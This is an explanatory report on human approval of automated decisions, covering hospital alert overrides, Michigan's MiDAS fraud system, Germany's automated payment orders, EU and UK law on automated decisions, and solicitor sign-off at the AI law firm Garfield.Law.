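Some hospital systems report even higher figures. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, or more than 2,300 a day. Staff overrode 98% of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that staff overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in the same year. Those alerts concerned 9,111 patients, or about eleven alerts per patient.

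A doctor who dismisses a false alert has done the right thing, so a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, the usual explanation. Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop paying proper attention to any of them. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% to over 90% between studies, so the override rate is a poor measure of safety. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 earlier reviews and found only one that stated how to measure fatigue. It recommends looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

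Ray and colleagues also suggest a rough check for alert fatigue. Doctors who are tired of alerts in general should override all kinds at similar rates, rather than at the different rates expected if they were judging each one. The overrides of allergy alerts look more like fatigue, because staff overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of other allergy alerts.

Doctors responded very differently to a more specific alert. Some people carry gene variants that make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers, and one health system alerted doctors who prescribed these drugs to such patients. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024, or 37%. The rate was 60% if the patient had taken such a drug before and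 4% otherwise. Doctors apparently considered whether the patient had already tolerated the drug, which suggests that the software could avoid many false alerts by checking the patient's history first.

### Overrides on drug cabinets

Nurses can be blocked in a similar way when they fetch a drug. Many hospital wards keep medicines in automated dispensing cabinets, which normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has approved it for that patient. A patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait for this check, and a ward may have no pharmacist at night or lose its connection to the pharmacy when the hospital's computers fail. The cabinets therefore have an override that releases certain drugs immediately.

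In December 2017 a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville prescribed the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old who was anxious about a scan. The drug-dispensing cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, searched for "VE", could not find Versed, and used the cabinet's override. She took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She missed several warnings, one of them on the cap of the vial, and the scanning area had no barcode reader to check the drug against the prescription. Murphey died the next day.

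The override was unnecessary because a pharmacist had already approved the sedative and the cabinet would have released it normally. The scan was not an emergency either. Vaught said that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day, partly to avoid delays while the hospital introduced a new records system. If staff use an emergency route that often, its warnings no longer signal that something is unusual. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to probation.

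The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, later tightened its advice on cabinets. It recommends that hospitals limit which drugs the override can release, require at least a spoken order before a nurse removes one, and review overrides afterwards. It also advises that searches require at least five letters of a drug's name, and typing "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium.

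Hospitals can follow this advice and still treat emergencies quickly, because it limits which drugs are available without the usual check but doesn't slow access to those drugs. The Philadelphia alert slowed everyone who needed an exception. A hospital could have kept that block and given doctors a faster way to get an exception for patients already known to need both drugs.

### Can AI reduce the false alerts?

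AI could in principle reduce false alerts by considering more of a patient's record than a fixed rule does. Results so far vary widely between systems, including among tools that detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model flagged 18% of the stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model missed two-thirds of all patients with sepsis. Epic has since revised it.

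A system from Johns Hopkins University gave more encouraging results at five hospitals in 2022. Among the patients with sepsis it flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when they did not. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and staff who confirm alerts quickly may also treat patients faster in other ways. A false sepsis alert takes up a clinician's time but, unlike a false prescribing block, does not withhold a drug.

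AI can also decide which existing prescribing alerts to hide. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of ways to prevent harm from drugs, reports that machine-learning systems can learn how individual doctors respond to alerts and suppress some of them. Studies at single hospitals have shown that this is feasible. The review also cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. Reducing the number of alerts might therefore improve the response to those that remain. However, the nurses assessed their own vigilance, and the busiest wards may have had both more alerts and more tired staff.

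Software that uses a language model can read the doctor's notes as well as the prescription. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool that did this across nearly 40,000 patient visits. It showed green when it found no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician could ignore and red for a serious concern that the clinician had to read before continuing. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI supplied the model and helped to run the study, so an independent test would be more convincing.

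If doctors often dismiss an important alert by mistake, software that uses their past behaviour to decide which alerts to hide will learn to hide that one. The override rate will then fall while patients become less safe. A hospital can check for this by asking pharmacists to review a sample of the hidden alerts and counting how many a doctor should have seen.

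## Automated legal decisions in Michigan and Germany

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people guilty of fraud, penalise them and start collecting the money with no human check. People it flagged had ten days to answer a questionnaire, which many never saw, whereas a doctor in Philadelphia whose prescription was blocked by a computer could ring a pharmacist at once. German courts have used computers for decades to order people to pay debts that no judge has examined. The Michigan and German systems both relied on the person affected to object, but objecting was much easier in Germany.

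### How a data mismatch became a fraud finding

A federal ruling from 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes the process. When every step ran automatically, it went as follows:

1. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and people who used paper had 14.
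3. If no reply came in time, or the claimant chose certain answers, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. It usually did this at night.
4. It sent notices of the finding, the overpayment and the penalty. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If nobody appealed, MiDAS demanded payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

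The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules that the agency had written. Fraud, unlike a mistake, requires an intent to mislead, and none of the rules could establish whether a claimant had that intent.

Some of the mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Clay, 2019) sets out the claimants' allegations, which the federal appeals court had to accept as true at that stage. They alleged that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over every week of the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for four weeks, loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other nine weeks. Spreading her $5,200 over 13 weeks gives $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden income nine times.

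Other mismatches came from missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the Detroit Free Press obtained records pointing to a serious fault in importing data. MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

The questionnaire gave claimants little chance to correct such errors because it did not explain why the agency suspected them. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, and then why they believed they were entitled to benefits. A claimant could deny intent in the first answer and still trigger a fraud finding with the second. An earlier version of the form had warned that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one omitted this warning.

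A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency did not follow this advice. Even under that proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer but not to agree with it, which would have given tired or busy examiners a good reason to agree.

### Short notice and large penalties

The penalty was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was under $500, and four times if it was $500 or more. An examiner opened a fraud case against Patti Jo Cahoo in May 2014, almost a year after her benefits had ended. She did not answer the questionnaire posted to her online account. In May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she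 was no longer claiming. The agency had taken more than a year to find fraud based on her failure to respond, so it could easily have taken another two weeks to send a letter by post.

The agency sent Kristen Mendyk paper letters, but to an address she had left. It collected almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016. Letters it sent from the end of 2014 came back as undeliverable, but it kept collecting. Mendyk conceded that she should have kept her address up to date and that she had misreported her wages, but said the misreporting was unintentional.

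In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested online within the time limit. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, while his protest was still unresolved. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits, and it later returned the money (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022).

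The state had a financial interest in these findings. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature had just used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

### What the 93% covers

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. It comes from a partial review. The system had flagged 53,633 cases, of which the agency, working with the US Department of Labor, had re-examined 22,427 by the end of 2016. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports. (Clay's opinion credits the figure to the state's Auditor General.)

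The agency then widened the review to every unappealed fraud finding from the period. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results separately for cases that a computer decided alone and cases that it passed to an investigator. Other reported percentages describe different sets of cases.

| Cases covered | Share of fraud findings that did not stand |
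|---|---|
| 22,427 cases re-examined by the end of 2016 | 93% |
| Cases reviewed in early 2017, from a set of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| 40,195 cases decided by computer alone and not appealed | 85% |
| 22,589 cases started by computer, passed to an investigator and not appealed | 44% |
| Cases that claimants had appealed, in a 2016 state audit | 92% |

The second row is an interim figure from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The last row comes from the audit summary in Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

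The completed review's figure of 85% is the best estimate for the computer's decisions because it is based on far more cases than the 93% figure. If the 40,195 cases include all 22,427 from the first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest, so the first batch was worse than average.

The agency says that in most reversed fraud findings, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS may therefore have identified many overpayments correctly but misjudged the intent. That error still mattered greatly to claimants, because a mistaken overpayment of $7,095 did not justify a penalty four times as large.

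Human involvement did not make the fraud findings reliable, since 44% still failed in cases where investigators had some involvement. The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Staff who made fraud findings used the same rules as MiDAS, including the rule that silence meant fraud. They were therefore likely to repeat its errors, as a second AI reviewer built on the same model would be.

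### The courts and the settlement

In early 2017, Michigan settled a first federal lawsuit that sought to change the system. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agreement, under which the agency would send fraud findings by post as well as email and continue to delay collection during appeals. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

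Compensation took longer. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could sue the state for money if it had taken their property without due process (fair notice and a chance to be heard). Two of the three dissenting judges argued that only the legislature could create such a right, while the third would have applied an older test and refused damages in this case. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people could share the money, an average of less than $6,700 each. The agency had separately been refunding more than $20.8 million to people after reversing its findings against them.

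Claims against individual officials failed. In 2019 the federal appeals court let a due-process claim proceed because claimants alleged that MiDAS had cut off benefits without a prior hearing. Sutton (2023) explains in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that the evidence later showed the four remaining claimants had lost no current benefits. The agency had sent each of them notices and allowed 30 days to appeal, and it took no money until months or years later. No earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful, so the two remaining supervisors were immune. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

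### What human review cost

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It told Michigan Public that trained staff have since investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information.

Under the rule for approval gates, this review seems easily worth its cost. If a false finding does $5,000 of harm, an examiner catches half of the false findings, and 85% of findings are false, each review prevents about $2,100 of harm on average. An hour of the examiner's time might cost $60. The delay did little additional harm in many of these cases, because the benefits had ended long before and the state was only trying to recover money.

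Delay matters more when a fraud check holds up current benefits. A later state audit, reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found about 800,000 fraud investigations still open in December 2022. In nearly 80% of them, the agency had made no payment on the claim. Claims had surged during the pandemic, so the backlog does not show how much human review alone slowed the agency. There seems to be no comparison of processing times just before and just after August 2015. Still, the audit shows that replacing automatic accusations with investigations can leave honest claimants waiting for money they need, much as a fraud hold does at a bank.

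### How the German order for payment works

A German creditor can obtain an enforceable claim without a trial if the debtor does not contest it. The order for payment (*Mahnbescheid*) covers fixed sums of money, such as an unpaid phone bill or invoice. Under the Code of Civil Procedure it works like this:

1. The creditor applies to a central court, usually online, giving the debtor's details, the amount and a short description of the debt. The creditor does not have to send evidence.
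2. A computer checks that the application is complete and consistent. It flags problems, such as a missing date or an implausible interest rate, for a court officer called a *Rechtspfleger*, who is legally trained but not a judge. The officer can ask for a correction or reject the application.
3. If the application passes, the computer issues the order and the court has it formally delivered. The order must state that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money.
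4. The debtor has two weeks to pay or object. A form comes with the order, and the debtor need not give reasons.
5. If the debtor objects, either side can have the case transferred to an ordinary court. The creditor must then set out the claim and prove it if the debtor disputes the facts.
6. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order. The debtor receives this too and has another two weeks to object, which sends the case to an ordinary court.

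By law, the computer-run courts should deal with an application by the next working day. They receive several million applications a year, and very roughly one debtor in ten objects. The *Rechtspfleger* therefore handles the exceptions, and judges see only the disputes that a party pursues.

A debtor can still object to the first order after the two-week limit if the court has not yet issued the enforcement order. If the court has already issued that order, it treats the late objection as an objection to it. A debtor who missed the second two-week deadline through no fault of their own, for instance because of a serious illness, can ask the court to reopen the case, normally up to a year after the deadline.

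Enforcement is the weakest point because a bailiff can start collecting as soon as the enforcement order exists, before the second two-week period ends. An objection does not automatically stop collection, so the debtor has to ask the court to suspend it. If the court later sets the order aside, the creditor must repay what it collected and compensate the debtor for the enforcement.

### Approval before the act or objection after it

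An institution can have a person approve each decision before it takes effect, or let decisions take effect unless someone objects and review only the disputed ones. Suppose a court issues 1,000 orders, 50 of them unfounded. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 and catches 80% of the errors leaves 10 unfounded orders standing. If the court instead waits for objections, and 60% of the people facing unfounded claims object, 20 unfounded orders stand. If another 70 debtors object to valid claims, the court has 100 cases to examine instead of 1,000.

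Many people would accept ten more errors in exchange for 900 fewer reviews, especially if the sums are small. But the number of added errors depends on how many orders are wrong to begin with. If 850 of the 1,000 were unfounded, as in Michigan's computer-only cases, 340 unfounded orders would stand even if 60% of the people who received them objected.

The right to object to an automated decision protects people only if they receive the notice, can object easily and can get back whatever they lose in the meantime. The Michigan and German systems differed on all three points.

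| | Michigan, 2013–2015 | German order for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Often only in an online account that the person no longer used | Formal delivery, with a record of it |
| Explanation | The questionnaire did not explain the suspicion | The order names the creditor, the debt and the amount |
| How to object | Answer questions that could themselves trigger a finding, or appeal within 30 days | Return a form, with no reasons needed |
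| What silence leads to | A fraud finding and a penalty of two or four times the overpayment | A second order, which the debtor can also contest |
| Effect of a timely objection | Collection sometimes continued | Stops the first order from becoming enforceable |
| Undoing a mistake | Refunds, often years later | Repayment and compensation if a court sets the order aside |

A German debtor usually knows whether a phone bill is theirs, while a Michigan claimant had to work out what the agency suspected and then show that a mistake from years earlier had been honest. The German order also covers only the debt, interest and costs, so a debtor who doesn't object to a wrong claim loses a limited amount.

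An institution could combine the two approaches by acting on silence only where a mistake is easy to reverse. In Michigan, for example, the agency could have automated letters about possible overpayments and left fraud findings to staff. This would have saved most of the clerical work without letting a computer decide what someone had intended.

### People who never respond

A low rate of objection is weak evidence of how many decisions are right. People who do not object may accept the claim, but they may also have moved house, not understood the letter or been too worried about money to open it.

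Michigan's review provides unusually good evidence because the agency re-examined the cases of people who had not appealed. The completed review and the appeals together covered 67,739 fraud findings, of which only 4,955, or about 7%, had been resolved on appeal. The agency re-examined the other 62,784 and reversed about 44,000, or 70%. An official who saw only the 7% figure in 2015 might have concluded that most people accepted the findings.

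Germany has no comparable count of unfounded orders that nobody contested. Its error rate is probably far lower than Michigan's, because creditors pay a fee for each application, know whom they have billed, and commit a crime if they knowingly file a false claim. Some lenders once used the procedure to enforce loans so harsh that a judge would probably have refused them, and relied on borrowers not to object. German law now excludes consumer loans with an annual interest rate more than twelve percentage points above the official base rate. The computer can check this from the application, so the exclusion protects even borrowers who never reply.

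German law also excludes cases in which the court could notify the debtor only by public announcement, because such a debtor would almost certainly never learn of the order. The creditor has to bring an ordinary lawsuit instead. For other debtors, delivery to the letterbox is enough, and someone who is away for two months may return to find an enforcement order.

A court could test uncontested orders by drawing a random sample each year and asking the creditors for evidence. Even 1,000 cases out of several million would show whether the share of unfounded orders was nearer to 1% or 10%. If one creditor's claims kept failing, the court could send all of that creditor's applications to an officer before issuing it any more orders.

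### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European law starts from a general restriction on decisions made without people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. It allows three exceptions:

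- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore still permits objection after the decision in many cases. As far as Article 22 applies to the German order for payment, the second exception is the obvious basis, since the Code of Civil Procedure expressly allows courts to process these applications by machine.

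An organisation could try to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having a person sign whatever the computer produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender made the decision and that SCHUFA only supplied information.

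The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been responsible for the decision under Article 22, because a human employee was involved at the lender and SCHUFA had made no loan decision. The court left a German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

By the same reasoning, if an examiner had applied MiDAS's rules and signed the result, it would probably still not have been a human decision. An organisation can check whether its reviewers are making the decisions by counting how often they depart from the computer's recommendation, and by finding out whether they see any information that the computer did not have. A signature can settle who is responsible, as it does when a lawyer files an AI draft, but it does not prove that anybody considered the case.

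### Britain's change of rule in 2025

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they have a lawful basis for using the data. They must also tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

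The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not count in Britain either. But the consequence is milder in Britain, where an organisation that relies on a token reviewer usually has to provide the safeguards. In the EU, it may have no legal basis for the decision.

The reform makes British law rely more on people objecting after a decision has been made. This could speed up routine decisions, such as approving a small loan, where a refused customer will probably notice and complain. It offers less protection to people who do not respond, because three of the four safeguards require the person to act. The Act also does not itself require an organisation to suspend a decision while somebody contests it. Michigan took Bauserman's tax refund even though he had contested its decision within the time limit.

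## Lawyer approval and court deadlines when AI does legal work

Michigan's claimants could lose thousands of dollars by missing a deadline they had never heard about. A law firm's client can similarly lose a sound case if an AI system's draft misses a court deadline while waiting for a lawyer's approval. But courts punish lawyers who file AI drafts without checking them, so a firm cannot simply drop the approval.

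Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, has to manage both risks. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it as the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales.

### What Garfield does at each step

Garfield uses language models to read documents and write drafts. Ordinary program code controls what the models may do. Philip Young, a co-founder and former commercial litigator, based this code on court procedure. He and his co-founder Daniel Long describe the process in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, and Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* adds the prices:

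1. The client uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Language models extract the facts, such as the parties and the amount, and the client sees what they extracted.
2. Program code applies fixed rules, including the £10,000 limit and the time limit for suing. Garfield also looks up a company in the public register to see whether it is solvent.
3. The client chooses a polite reminder for £2 or a letter before action, the formal warning that precedes a claim, for £7.50. The letter tells the debtor that Garfield is an AI system.
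4. If the debtor disputes the debt, Garfield asks the client for more information and drafts a reply.
5. If the debtor still does not pay, Garfield sends a claim to the county court electronically. If the debtor ignores the claim, Garfield applies for default judgment, which a claimant can win because the other side has not responded.
6. If the debtor defends the claim, Garfield prepares the documents for trial. A person has to argue the case in court.

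The client must approve every step. Garfield may not propose case law (earlier judgments that support an argument) because language models sometimes invent it. The ban has little effect on small debt cases, which mostly depend on facts and procedure.

A client can tell whether a letter gives the right invoice date but usually can't judge whether the claim is legally sound, so a solicitor checks the documents too. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

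### When checking moves to samples

Young checked every output himself at first, which the Law Gazette noted would not be viable if the system became popular. He planned to switch to "a risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results. Developers also use this kind of staged approval for AI agents in medicine and software.

The switch had apparently not happened by spring 2026. In 2025 a High Court ruling, *Mazur*, raised doubts about who may conduct litigation. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that Young said after the ruling that a solicitor checked each document before it went out. In April 2026 he told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer still checked documents that language models had helped to create.

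He also said that lawyers rarely needed to change anything, and that "the human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit". But lawyers can make few corrections because they review inattentively, as well as because the drafts are good. The firm could test for inattention by adding drafts with known errors to the queue.

A firm needs to check many documents without finding a serious error before it can justify checking only a sample. If 1% of documents had serious errors, a solicitor who checked 300 at random would still find none about 5% of the time. Finding none in 300 therefore suggests a rate below 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires finding none in about 3,000.

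Sampling is also better at measuring errors than at preventing them. A solicitor who checks one document in ten at random will miss about nine-tenths of the errors. A risk-based sample could reduce the harm by including every claim form and every case close to a deadline, but only a few of the £2 reminders.

### The first year of claims

By June 2026, clients had started more than 600 claims through Garfield, and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. These are Garfield's own figures, and they do not show how many claims failed, how many drafts a solicitor corrected or whether any deadline passed while a draft was waiting for approval.

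Some debtors pay as soon as they receive a formal letter. A transport consultancy recovered about £7,000 for £7.50 in fees, according to Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery*.

The firm's first trial was on 14 May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, was suing a hospitality business over unpaid fees. Garfield drafted her claim, her answer to the company's counterclaim and four witness statements, then instructed a barrister, Dominic Li, shortly before the hearing. She won £7,000, and the court dismissed the counterclaim.

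Her Garfield fees came to about £400. The Lawyer Portal (2026) estimates that a traditional solicitor would charge about £2,500 just to prepare the claim documents in a disputed case. But Garfield's price excluded outside costs such as court fees, which for a claim of this size are £455 to start it and £345 for the hearing.

Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) described the case as won without a lawyer handling any pre-trial work, which is hard to reconcile with Young's account of a lawyer checking drafts. Li said the documents were "more than sufficient" for the trial. The court has not published its judgment, and the case depended on a spoken agreement, so the win is weak evidence of how reliable Garfield's documents are in general.

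Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, doubts that complaints systems are ready for services in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. He was discussing LawFairy, an immigration service that the SRA authorised as a law firm in February 2026. He also warned that a system built on fixed rules may not recognise when a case falls under an exception. Garfield's clients have a named solicitor to hold responsible, but that solicitor would protect them less if the firm moved to checking only a sample of its work.

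### How a late document ends a right

In England a creditor normally has six years to sue over an unpaid invoice. After that, the debtor can defeat the claim by relying on the time limit, however clear the debt. A defendant normally has 14 days to respond after receiving the details of the claim. If no defence arrives in time, the claimant can ask for default judgment. The company could likewise have asked for judgment on its counterclaim if Taquidir had not answered it in time.

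Some of these losses can be reversed. An English court can set aside a default judgment if the defendant has a real prospect of winning and applies promptly. Other deadlines are stricter. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a US federal judge mistakenly gave a prisoner 17 days to file an appeal when the law allowed 14. He filed after the 14 days but within the 17, and the Supreme Court held that he had lost the right to appeal.

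In this invented example, a café owes a photographer £7,000, and the six-year limit for bringing a claim ends at midnight on a Wednesday. The court's online service accepts claims until then.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, 5:40 p.m. | The photographer uploads the invoice, and the AI system drafts a claim |
| 5:55 p.m. | She approves the draft |
| 6:00 p.m. | The draft joins the solicitor's queue, but the solicitor has gone home |
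| Midnight | The time limit expires |
| Thursday, 8:40 a.m. | The solicitor approves the draft without changes, and the system files it |

If the photographer had an 80% chance of winning, the claim was worth £5,600 before midnight and almost nothing afterwards if the café raised the time limit. If 2% of drafts contain an error that would lose the case, and the solicitor catches 80% of those errors, the review was worth about £90 (1.6% of £5,600). That justifies ten minutes of a solicitor's time on an ordinary day, but it doesn't justify missing the deadline and losing the claim.

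Having a solicitor on call would be safer than filing the draft unchecked. Filing it unchecked would have preserved the claim, and English rules generally let a claimant correct a claim form before the defendant receives it, but a claim against the wrong company may be impossible to correct once the time limit has passed. The solicitor would also be responsible for a document nobody had reviewed. The system could detect the deadline at 5:40, and even a £200 call-out fee would be small compared with a £5,600 loss. If nobody answered, the system could prompt the photographer to file the claim herself on the court's website.

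A defendant's firm has a simpler fallback. In most English claims, it can file a short acknowledgment form that extends the time for a defence from 14 to 28 days. The form contains few facts and no legal argument, so the firm could reasonably let an AI system file it without waiting for a full review. The hospital in Shanghai similarly let prescriptions proceed if a pharmacist did not respond in time.

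### When the filing system fails

US federal courts generally allow more time to file when their own systems fail. Under rule 6(a)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if the clerk's office is inaccessible on the last day for filing, the deadline normally moves to the next accessible day that is not a weekend or legal holiday. The rule does not define "inaccessible", but its drafters gave a failure of the electronic filing system as an example.

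Courts differ on failures at the filer's end. Some local rules expressly exclude problems with the filer's own internet connection, hardware or software. Others let anyone who files late because of a technical failure ask the judge for relief. The judge may then consider the length of the delay, the reason for it, any harm to the other side and whether the filer acted in good faith.

Two decisions from one federal appeals court illustrate which filing problems a court may excuse. In *Farzana K. v. Indiana Department of Education* (2007), a lawyer tried to file a complaint online on the last day but entered the number of an old case, and the court's computer rejected it. The appeals court treated the complaint as on time, reasoning that a clerk may not reject a document for a defect of form, so court software may not either. In *Justice v. Town of Cicero* (2012), the same court refused to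 excuse a late motion and warned that a prudent lawyer leaves time for difficulties at the filer's end.

A half-finished filing may not count. In *Franklin v. McHugh* (2015), another appeals court dismissed an appeal because the lawyer had not completed the last step of the online filing process by the deadline. An AI agent that stops at a confirmation screen to ask for permission could leave its client in the same position.

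A court is therefore likely to treat an outage at a firm's AI supplier as the firm's own problem, and a draft waiting for an absent solicitor involves no technical failure. A firm that expects a delay should ask for more time before the deadline. Under the US rules, it needs only a good reason if it asks before the deadline, but if it asks later it must also show that its neglect was excusable.

### What happens when nobody checks

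Lawyers must verify what they file, even if another person or an AI drafted it. In the United States, a lawyer who signs a court document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Munir* (2026), an English tribunal warned that lawyers who fail to supervise AI properly are likely to be referred to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

In the best-known failure, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over invented cases that one of the lawyers had obtained from ChatGPT. Penalties have since grown. In 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 after they submitted false citations, some of which had almost persuaded him.

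Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about invented citations and similar AI errors. The database, which doesn't include errors that nobody notices, had passed 500 cases by November 2025. New cases fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Law360's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*. The decline could mean that lawyers are checking more carefully or that the tools have improved, but judges may also have stopped writing about every instance.

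Large firms with many reviewers also make mistakes when they use AI for court work. In 2026 Pinsent Masons misled the High Court in London with material based on AI search results and referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The US firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to admit that one of its court filings contained AI errors.

Judges' offices have also issued AI-assisted orders without their usual review. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. The judges later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

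Checking whether a case exists is quick, though reading it to see whether it supports the argument takes much longer. In *AI and Chambers* (Sonaike), a barrister recalls asking ChatGPT for help and receiving an unfamiliar Court of Appeal judgment. He searched two legal databases, looked up the reference, which belonged to a different case, and then searched the web. If each check takes three minutes, 20 citations take an hour. A lawyer with only half an hour before a deadline can check ten and delete the other ten, which may weaken the argument but keeps invented cases out of court.

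### Does sign-off limit cheap legal help?

The case against compulsory sign-off is strongest for the cheapest work. If a solicitor's time costs £100 an hour, a £7.50 letter pays for four and a half minutes and a £2 reminder for 72 seconds, with nothing left for the firm's other costs. Young estimates that between £6 billion and £23 billion of small debts go uncollected in England each year. If review makes regulated help too expensive, some of the people owed this money will use a general chatbot instead, without a solicitor to catch its mistakes or insurance to cover them.

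There are probably enough solicitors to do the checking. If the £6 billion consists of 3 million debts of £2,000 and each takes 50 minutes to check, the review would take 2.5 million hours a year. That is the work of about 1,600 solicitors, or roughly 1% of those practising in England and Wales. The figure would be lower if many debtors paid after the first letter.

Sign-off can also increase the supply of legal help when checking a draft takes less time than writing one. Stanford Law School worked with a legal aid organisation on a system that would draft demand letters for a lawyer to review quickly, so the same staff could help more clients. Conclusive Legal, a British firm for disputes between £10,000 and £100,000, has a solicitor approve every document, according to Entrepreneur United Kingdom's *The £12bn SME justice gap*. For claims of that size, an hour's review adds little to the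 cost. Even in Taquidir's much smaller case, court fees were £800, twice what she paid Garfield.

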